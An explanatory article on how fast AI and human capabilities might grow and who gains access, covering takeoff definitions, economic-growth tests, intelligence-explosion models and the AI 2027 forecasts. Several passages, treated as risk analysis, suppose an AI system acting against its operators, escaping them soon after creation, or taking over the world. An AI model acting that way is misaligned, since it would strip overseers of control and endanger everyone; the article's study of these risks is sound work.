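# Gradual or Rapid Capability Gains, and Who Should Have Access, in Human and Machine Enhancement

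## The question and its background

The debate over capability gains in humans and machines is about how fast people and AI systems should become more capable, and who should have access to the new abilities. One example is the ability to design an effective medicine from only a description of a disease. Most adults might acquire it over twenty years, through better schooling, better tools and perhaps drugs that sharpen memory. Or a single organisation might acquire it in one year, by building an AI system that it keeps to itself. The ability is the same in both cases, but they differ in how long people have to get used to it and how many can put it to good or bad use.

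Some writers think that gradual capability gains and wide access lower the chance of a catastrophe. Others expect machine capabilities to rise so fast that only a few actors control them, or no one does. Still others think wide access is itself dangerous.

### Speed and access

A capability gain is an increase in the range or difficulty of the tasks that a person, a group or an AI system can carry out. Gains are gradual when they come in steps small enough, and far enough apart, for people to observe each one and respond to it. They are rapid when they arrive faster than institutions and people working on safety can respond. The twenty years and the one year in the example are only illustrations, because a software fix, a new school curriculum and a treaty take very different amounts of time. A pace slow enough for a software fix may be too fast for a treaty.

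Access is broad when many people, firms and countries can use a capability, however they get access to it. A person may run an AI system on their own computer or send requests to a company that runs it. That company can refuse some requests or withdraw the service, so a single owner can control a capability that hundreds of millions of people use.

The speed of capability gains and access to them can vary separately. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, covers takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The chapter discusses how quickly AI improves under one heading and how concentrated power becomes among AI systems and their owners under another. It allows that speed may influence concentration, but a given speed does not determine who ends up with the capability. Gains can be gradual or rapid, and access broad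 or narrow, so four combinations are possible.

| | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual gains | Literacy, which spread to much of humanity over many centuries | A craft technique that a guild refines over generations and keeps secret |
| Rapid gains | AI chat services, which gained hundreds of millions of users within a few years | A new AI system that a company uses only within its own walls |

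The examples in the lower row come from the recent history of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer did. It also describes capabilities that improve quickly while evidence about the risks comes in slowly, which is close to what "rapid" means here. Access was broad but uneven. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The report also notes that outsiders know very little about systems that companies use only internally.

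### Enhancement in humans and in machines

Enhancement is any deliberate increase in what a human or a machine can do, beyond repairing a defect. Philosophers who write about humans often use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) limits it to biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. This definition excludes education, which is probably the form of enhancement societies have the most experience with. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a broader view in *Transhumanist Values* (2003), which included psychological skills and the design of economic and social institutions as well as medicine and gadgets.

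Methods of human enhancement range from the ordinary to the hypothetical. Education adds knowledge and skill. Drugs can act on memory, concentration, wakefulness and mood. In genetic selection, a clinic tests embryos from in vitro fertilisation and the parents choose which one to implant. Devices can also be implanted in the body or brain, and might one day add a sense that humans lack, such as the perception of infrared light.

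Brain emulation, which many writers call uploading, is the most radical proposal. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes how it would work. Technicians would scan a particular brain in fine detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices into powerful microscopes. They would use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons, then combine it with computational models of each type of neuron. A powerful computer would run the emulation, and if the procedure succeeded, the person's memory and personality would continue as software. Even enthusiasts disagree about whether the emulation would be conscious or would be the same person.

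The line between treatment and enhancement is less clear than the definition suggests. Surgery that strengthens an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no technology is an enhancement in itself, only in how it is used, and that developers of almost any intervention can cite a medical use when they seek permission to test and sell it. Doctors regard vaccines as ordinary medicine, yet a vaccine raises a healthy person's resistance above its natural level, and Bostrom counts vaccination as an enhancement of the immune system. The distinction is still useful, but this overlap means that a new human capability may well reach the public first as a therapy.

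The question of repair hardly comes up with machines. Developers have three main ways to make an AI system more capable. The first is training. A model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers give the model billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. They then refine it further, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics or working computer code. The second way is to build software around the model that gives it a memory, a web browser and other tools, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps as an "agent". The third is to use more computing power, either for a larger training run or to let the model work longer before it answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025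 have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from computing power applied when the model is used.

The main difference between human and machine enhancement is that a machine's abilities can be copied. The initial training of a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But the result is a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy, although running each copy still takes chips. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the hardware used to train a very powerful model could afterwards run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Abilities can also pass between models without copying the file. In distillation, developers train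 a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

Each biological human has to be enhanced separately. A factory can make a million doses of a drug, but each person has to take it, and responses vary. A surgeon fits implants one patient at a time. A selected embryo becomes one child, who takes about two decades to grow up, and every pupil has to learn to read from the beginning. Brain emulation would be the exception, because it would turn a human mind into software. Bostrom pointed out that an uploaded person could make back-up copies and travel as information at the speed of light.

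Copying a model costs little, which makes very wide access possible but not certain. The owner can give the file to everyone or run a million instances of it in a private data centre.

### Three sources of catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or lasting tyranny. Other definitions set very different thresholds. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies the term when an advanced AI model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the examples of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risk is narrower still, covering only outcomes that would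 wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential.

Harm on this scale could come about in three ways that bear on speed and access.

Accidents and loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. An AI system might act against its operators' intentions, and they might be unable to stop it. In human enhancement, an inheritable genetic change might turn out to be harmful only after many families had adopted it.

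Misuse by many is the danger that a very large number of people will gain a destructive capability. Most of them may be harmless, but it takes only one determined person to use a weapon of mass killing.

Domination by a few is the danger that one government, company or group gains a large enough lead to impose its will on everyone else and keep doing so.

Amodei makes much the same division with a thought experiment. Suppose a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. A national security adviser would have to ask whether the country had hostile aims of its own, whether terrorists could hire some of its inhabitants, and whether a dictator or a rogue company controlled it. Amodei also worries about economic disruption and the indirect effects of very fast change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill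 and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise lists AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and mechanisms that concentrate power separately among ten "grand challenges".

Domination needs careful treatment because unequal power is common and rarely leads to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not establish a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The explanation may involve AI that works exactly as its operators intend. The three dangers can also overlap. For example, a group trying to dominate others with AI might lose control of it.

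### From Good's machine to OpenAI

The idea that machines might improve machines is almost as old as the electronic computer. Muehlhauser (2012) traces a forerunner of this idea, in a timeline called *AI Risk & Opportunity*, to the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann argued in 1949 that automata below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler automata, but that those above it could build automata more complex than themselves, and the process could become "explosive". In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long and to take control at some stage.

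The British statistician I. J. Good turned these hints into a definite sequence of steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of the baby Newton only a little more again. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought science would then develop explosively, far faster than it ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

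The same essay discusses human enhancement and access. Good wrote that if machine intelligence reached a limit, the main hope of explosive progress would be specially bred men and women, who might find a way past it. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

The version that later writers quote appeared three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. The first ultraintelligent machine would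 be the last invention that humans needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Bostrom leaves out this condition when quoting the passage, though Gizmodo has printed it in full.

The argument describes a loop of self-improvement but does not specify how long each cycle takes. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) noted that each improvement makes an AI better at finding the next one, which would speed up the loop, but that the easiest improvements tend to come first, which would slow it down.

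Early attempts at human enhancement included eugenics programmes, which many countries ran in the early twentieth century to try to improve the population by controlling who had children. According to Bostrom, American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963. The German programme led to the murder of millions. After the Second World War, few people wanted a state to design better humans. The biologist Julian Huxley nevertheless wrote in 1957 that the human species could transcend itself, and suggested the word "transhumanism" for that belief.

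An organised transhumanist movement formed only at the end of the 1980s. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute's email list brought together people interested in longer lives, AI and brain emulation, and was at first strongly libertarian. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which sought academic respectability and welcomed members of any political view. Its programme was based on individual choice, and Bostrom added the condition that everyone should have the opportunity to use the new technologies.

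Good's idea reached transhumanists largely through the writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Some transhumanists thought this "singularity" was likely, while others expected that progress in AI would never bring very sudden change.

In December 2015, a group of researchers and technology investors founded OpenAI (2015) as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and a billion dollars committed by its backers. The announcement made access to AI part of the company's stated purpose, expressing the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted this wording at the time, and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015)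 reproduced it from the press release. The copy on OpenAI's website now lacks the word "safely".

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI, while the leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

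## What counts as gradual or rapid

People who argue about whether AI will take off slowly or fast often mean different things by those words. Of the two best-known definitions, one measures how long the takeoff lasts and the other measures how the world economy grows on the way.

### Two definitions

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines takeoff speed by the time it takes to get from an AI system roughly as capable as a human to one that is strongly superintelligent. A strongly superintelligent system is far more intelligent than all of present humanity combined. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom expected that a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and developers time to test each more powerful system before building the next.

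CeSIA's textbook chapter calls a takeoff slow if capabilities improve over months or years, a pace Bostrom calls moderate. Bostrom's scheme has no category for a takeoff that lasts three weeks.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the second definition in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. It uses world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. A takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year one. If output never doubles within a year, neither label applies.

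Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience. It includes a four-year doubling of output, which requires growth of about 19% a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the historical trend at 2.07%, which doubles output in about 34 years.

The table shows two invented growth paths. Both start from an output of 100, and both have their first one-year doubling in year 8.

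| Year | Growth, path A | Output at year's end, path A | Growth, path B | Output at year's end, path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 15% | 133 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 20% | 159 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 25% | 199 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 40% | 279 | 3% | 119 |
| 7 | 60% | 446 | 30% | 155 |
| 8 | 100% | 893 | 100% | 310 |

Path A passes the test for a slow takeoff. Its output more than doubles in four years, from 116 at the end of year 2 to 279 at the end of year 6, and the one-year doubling does not start until a year later. Path B fails because its output grows by only 42% in its best four-year stretch before year 8, from the end of year 3 to the end of year 7.

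"Slow" is an odd word for path A, on which the economy grows almost ninefold in eight years. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took 150 years, a slow takeoff would take between 18 months and 15 years. The blog post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that policymakers will hear "slow" and assume they have plenty of time. It adds that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner than a sudden one, because developers would be using AI to improve AI throughout.

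The same events can also be rapid under one definition and gradual under the other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, points out that this would happen if a laboratory made rapid gains before releasing anything. The period Bostrom measures would have begun while world output stayed on trend.

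Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy offers a third measure. It is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means the AI is good enough and there is enough computing power to run the copies needed. The measure excludes the time employers take to adopt the technology.

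### Economic history

Christiano's criterion can be applied to the past because it works at any scale. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts asked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. The researchers used Wikipedia's estimates of world output, most of which came from a dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, they calculated how long the latest doubling had taken, then looked for such an earlier doubling.

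They found two apparent exceptions. Between 4000 and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that coincides with the beginning of agriculture, it doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. A third case came close, because output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. It does not count, since output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Some of the growth after 1300 was also recovery from a decline.

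The Industrial Revolution is not among the exceptions. By this criterion it was slow, since earlier and longer doublings led up to it.

The two exceptions are weak evidence that a fast takeoff has precedents. Nobody recorded world output in 4000 BC, and the estimates are sparse. AI Impacts had to extrapolate for the earlier exception. Output had grown by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years, and at that pace the $1.8 billion of growth needed to double it would have taken about 45,000 years. The study also has a note from May 2020 that its spreadsheet was "temporarily wrong", which was still there after the last update that September.

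### Objections to measuring output

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He doesn't think output is the right measure, because that date could come years before growth rises, or after it.

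Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might have drastic effects before it speeds up economic growth. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design and test new products, build factories and displace established competitors, and they need AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. Gaining political influence may take much less. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth it to a political faction, yet would barely affect world output. Rival powers might also keep their best systems for themselves, so the economy never benefits. In the extreme case, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects, growth stays at about 5% a year, giving no warning, until everyone dies within seconds.

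Kokotajlo also offers a historical parallel in which conquest came before rapid growth. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth took off only around 1850.

One reader replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the parallel supported his view less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, since growth would probably rise there first. Christiano still expected growth to rise before any point of no return. He thought AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products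 did, so companies could use each generation before a much better one arrived. Economic history cannot settle this disagreement, which is about which abilities come first and how quickly each takes effect.

Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff not by output but by five conditions in the period before the point of no return: there are smaller failures to learn from, the leading AI systems are diverse, many people are worried about the risk, progress is spread across many projects, and the world is visibly strange. He admits this is less precise. It has another drawback for anyone asking how speed affects access. If a takeoff counts as slow only when many projects share in the progress, slow takeoffs spread power by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise.

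A different objection is that steady technical progress can look sudden in economic data. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. The AI part may grow steadily for years while it is still too small to affect the total.

Christiano's reply included a simple model in which human workers produce 100 a year, AI does the same kinds of work, and total output is the sum of the two. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that, AI produced about 1 and the total was 101, so output had almost doubled by the time it reached 200. A little growth in human output would complete that doubling, which makes the takeoff slow.

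If AI output instead quadruples every year, the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grows at a steady rate throughout. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 50 to 200 and the total from 150 to 300. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced only 0.2, so total output had grown by only half over those four years.

Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely in the real economy than in this model. People and AI probably produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, so AI would raise output earlier. Computers and factories also take time to build. The other side in the exchange thought the gain from working together was small enough to ignore, but agreed that a large gain would make a slow takeoff likely. Christiano conceded that some reasonable measures of output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending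 on the value assigned to AI research.

Output statistics can also understate large differences between technologies. Suppose AI makes half of the goods in a typical $100 basket ten times cheaper and leaves the other half at the old price. The basket now costs $55. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket still costs just over $50, so measured output would barely differ between the two cases.

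### Four meanings of "fast"

"Fast" can refer to the rate of change, a sudden jump, how quickly a capability comes into wide use, or how little time people have to respond. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

An AI system whose capability doubles every month, on some agreed scale, improves without any jumps, and anyone who knows the trend can predict next month's level. But a team that needs a week to fix a fault will finish when the system is only 17% more capable, while a regulator that needs a year to act will face a system about 4,000 times as capable as when it started. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski.

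Growth can be smooth even as each doubling takes less time than the last. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes two kinds of faster-than-exponential growth. If capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3), and A passes every finite level within two years. If the rate is proportional to A log A, doubling times shrink more slowly. Starting from A = 2, they might be 12 months, then 7, 5, 4 and 3, and A never becomes infinite. Ten doublings take just under two years on the first path and about three and a half on the second. Ord expects something to stop the real process before it reaches infinity. But on either path, a pace that people could keep up with at first would later become too fast for them, without any jump in capability.

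Jumps in capability are not always dangerous. Researchers can measure a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. If a technique improves by 1% a year, twenty years of progress in one day is a huge jump by that measure, but it makes the technique only 22% better, which people can probably absorb.

Whether progress looks gradual also depends on whether an observer sees a company's internal systems or only its public releases. If an internal system doubles in capability every month and the company releases a new version once a year, its staff see steady growth while the public sees a 4,000-fold jump. Ord warns that AI systems that build their successors could make the jump in capability between releases larger, and society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power.

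A laboratory could make a large jump that takes ten years to spread. According to Sarma and colleagues, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. Signing up for a service is much quicker than reorganising a factory around it. In the ten-year example, people would have up to ten years to prepare for harms that depend on wide use, such as misuse by large numbers of people, but no such period for harms that can start in the laboratory. The system might escape its operators in the first week, or its owners might use it against everyone else while they alone have it.

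The time left to respond therefore depends on the kind of harm and the people responding, as well as the technology. One commenter on the post about the word "slow" suggested measuring the time from when senior officials recognize what is coming to when AI systems could take over the world if they tried. The commenter noted that both moments depend partly on who is in government and how capable its institutions are. AI can also help with the response. If it doubles the speed of safety research, each month of warning allows as much research as two months would have before.

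### A working test

Sarma and colleagues ask whether improvements in AI will be "observable in time to respond". That question gives a more useful test than calendar time or world output. Gains are gradual if people can detect a problem and act on it before the next large step. A step is large if it could make the existing remedy fail or create a new way to cause serious harm.

If the next large step in capability is six months away, gains are gradual enough for engineers who can find and repair a fault in six weeks, but too rapid for a problem that needs a new law, which takes three years. So anyone who calls gains gradual has to specify the harm and who is supposed to deal with it. Gradual gains only give people the chance to act. They may still ignore the problem, and if the first failure is a catastrophe, there may be nothing left to correct.

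The test also applies to human enhancement. Suppose clinics select embryos for some trait, and a harmful side effect appears only when the children turn twenty. If the clinics introduce a much stronger method every five years, they will have introduced several more before anyone discovers the harm caused by the first. The gains would be rapid with respect to that harm, even though each step would have seemed slow at the time.

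## How fast machine capability can rise

Human researchers have done most of the work of improving AI so far. They think of a change, test it on a model and keep it if it helps. Companies have sped this up mainly by hiring more people and buying more chips. People who expect rapid gains think AI systems will take over the research themselves and set off the feedback loop that Good called an intelligence explosion. A simple model from the economics of research shows what determines the loop's speed.

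### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 copies of an AI system, all of them doing AI research. After some months they make the system twice as efficient, so the same chips can run 2,000 copies. Progress speeds up if those 2,000 copies double the efficiency again in less time than the first 1,000 took.

Twice as many researchers get more done, but usually less than twice as much, because they duplicate work and wait for each other's results. The remaining improvements also take more effort to find, because the first 1,000 researchers have already found the easiest ones.

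In the model, A stands for the level of software, meaning how much useful work a fixed number of chips can do. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to:

(research effort)ᵃ × A⁻ᵇ

The exponent a describes how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.6, twice the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent b describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 0.4, each doubling of A makes progress about 24% slower for the same effort. While humans do the research, effort doesn't rise with A, so growth slows unless the company keeps adding people. When AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, effort rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate becomes proportional to Aᵃ⁻ᵇ. Each doubling then takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before.

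With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take just under six years, and the eleventh takes three months. With the values swapped, each doubling takes about 115% as long as the last, so ten doublings take about 20 years and the eleventh takes four years. In both cases, software becomes about 1,000 times as good after ten doublings.

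Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = a/b, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. The loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At exactly 1, software grows at a steady exponential rate. In the first case above, r is 1.5 and A reaches infinity in less than eight years under the formula, so anyone who uses it has to add a ceiling.

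Gains can be rapid even when r is below 1, because r doesn't measure the starting speed. In the swapped case, if the first doubling took two weeks instead of a year, the first ten would take about nine months, even though each took longer than the one before.

### Estimating the returns

Before machine learning produced useful data, writers who expected an explosive rise relied partly on evidence from human evolution, as Yudkowsky did in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only six or seven million years ago. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and built in much the same way, yet humans have developed science and built spacecraft. If a modest change in a brain can have such large effects, a modest change in an AI system might too.

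Christiano pointed out a weakness in this comparison. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so they may be much worse at both than a similar brain could be if it had been selected for them. AI developers try to make each system useful, so they are less likely to leave so much ability unused. Humans also owe much of their power to knowledge passed on by earlier generations. The comparison doesn't give a value for r.

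Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate the speed and size of such an explosion from recent AI research. Their scenario begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI copies that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The number of chips stays the same, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety. Their estimate depends on four uncertain inputs.

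| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when AI takes over the research | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Benefit of doubling the researchers working at once (1 would double the pace) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden used several methods to estimate the initial speed-up. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers' answers implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast when they were asked for a total, and 28 times as fast when they were asked about each source of gain separately. A simple economic model gave 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems would probably have found the easiest improvements already.

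Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r starts from image recognition research, where Epoch AI found that each doubling of the number of researchers went with 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. They doubled this to 2.8 because more efficient training also lets a company train a more capable model, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the initial training. They lowered it to 3 because the scenario has no growth in chips for experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find easy improvements that work only on larger hardware. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 because they expect returns to get worse as software approaches its limits. The result is 1.2, just high enough for the loop to accelerate. Without the first adjustment, the same steps would give about 0.6, and the loop would slow down from the start.

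The distance to the limits involves the most guesswork. The authors assume that the first AI able to take over the research will need about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in 30 years of learning, so there would be a lot of room for improvement even if the brain were the limit. They also think the brain is far from the best possible learner, since people spend much of their lives on things unrelated to their work and learn things in a poor order. They estimate the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten counts as a year of progress.

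Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. They assume that software and chips have each contributed half of recent progress, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of progress took place within one year, and in about 40%, that much progress took four months or less. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, and the first version of ChatGPT. In about 20% of the simulations, at least ten years of progress took place within a year.

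If all four inputs are at their medians, most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, which shortens software's doubling time from about three months to about 11 days. The feedback loop shortens it only to about 10 days before r falls below 1 and progress begins to slow. By the end of the year, a doubling takes about a month, and software has doubled about 26 times, equal to a little over three years of overall progress.

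Two changes to the model made little difference. The first makes the company shorten its training runs as progress speeds up, which raised the estimated chance of three years' progress in one year from 56% to 57%. The second has AI take over the research gradually. The authors call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. But progress at three times the usual speed would leave people a third of the usual time between large steps.

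### Chips as a bottleneck

AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which need chips. If a company's research labour grows 900-fold while its number of chips stays the same, each unit of labour has 1/900 as much computing power. Most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

The disagreement is over how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily replace another. Davidson and Houlden set it to 1 and give labour and computing power equal weight, so 900 times as much labour gives 30 times as much research input, before allowing for researchers getting in each other's way. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same labour gives less than twice as much research input, and adding a million more researchers would barely help. The initial speed-up would then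 be small, and improvements in software would do little to increase it. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose work Davidson and Houlden discuss, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

One reply is that researchers could use chips much better than they do now by running smaller experiments, stopping failing ones early and wasting less computing power on programming mistakes. In interviews for the forecast *AI 2027*, AI researchers thought that they would progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. But a tenfold cut is much smaller than the 900-fold cut in the scenario, so the interviews only weakly support an elasticity near 1.

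Another reply concerns experiments that use about as much computing power as training a leading AI model. These may be the most informative, but growth in computing power hasn't let companies run more of them, because leading models have grown too. Algorithms improved even without more of these experiments. Many improvements made after initial training also need fewer chips, and AI researchers could concentrate on those. The model assumes a fixed number of chips, but a real company would keep buying more.

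These replies make it likely that extra research labour would help, but not necessarily by the amount assumed in the model. No company has increased its research labour 900-fold while keeping its number of chips fixed, so the elasticity at that scale is unknown.

### AI 2027 and its successors

The best-known forecast of a rapid rise is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates first its programming and then its research. AI goes from an excellent programmer to a superhuman researcher in eight months, and becomes superhuman at every intellectual task within another five. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that 20% of their own simulations show faster progress than this.

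In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group had previously forecast. Most of the change came from a different estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, rather than from new evidence about AI systems.

The new model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of a company's programming. In the second, it acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and drawing the right lessons from the results. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself. Better programming helps less and less as experiments use up the company's chips, so the outcome depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce. Simulated outcomes range from a takeoff within a few months to one that stalls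 until the company gets more chips. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year at 30%, and in under three years at 60%.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its scenario *AI 2027* with actual events. It found that progress had gone at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of that pace, AI would be able to take over all of a company's programming by the middle of 2027. This assessment is not independent, because the group was grading its own scenario. The group also reported some failed predictions. The survey it used to measure public concern about AI showed no increase, and China did not appear to have merged its AI projects into a national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

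The same update includes a simple forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track the excess above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from mid-2026, full automation would arrive in spring 2028.

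The 21-month result is sensitive to two of its three inputs. It rises to 33 months if programmers start out only 1.2 times as fast, and to 42 months if the excess doubles every ten months instead of every five. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

Both sensitive inputs are hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, advises caution with self-reported estimates of the gains from AI, which were about four times at Anthropic and about two times in METR's own research (METR 2026). An earlier METR experiment found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this estimate was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

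The evidence for the doubling time is weaker still. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at 1.25 in September 2025 and at 4 about seven months later. The earlier figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey, so part of the rise could come from the change of method. The later survey also concerned an unusually capable model. After correcting for that, the forecasters got a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

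A different problem with the threshold is the assumption that AI which makes human programmers 20 times as fast could also work without them. One reader objected that a speed-up of any size is lost if the AI still needs a human and the human leaves.

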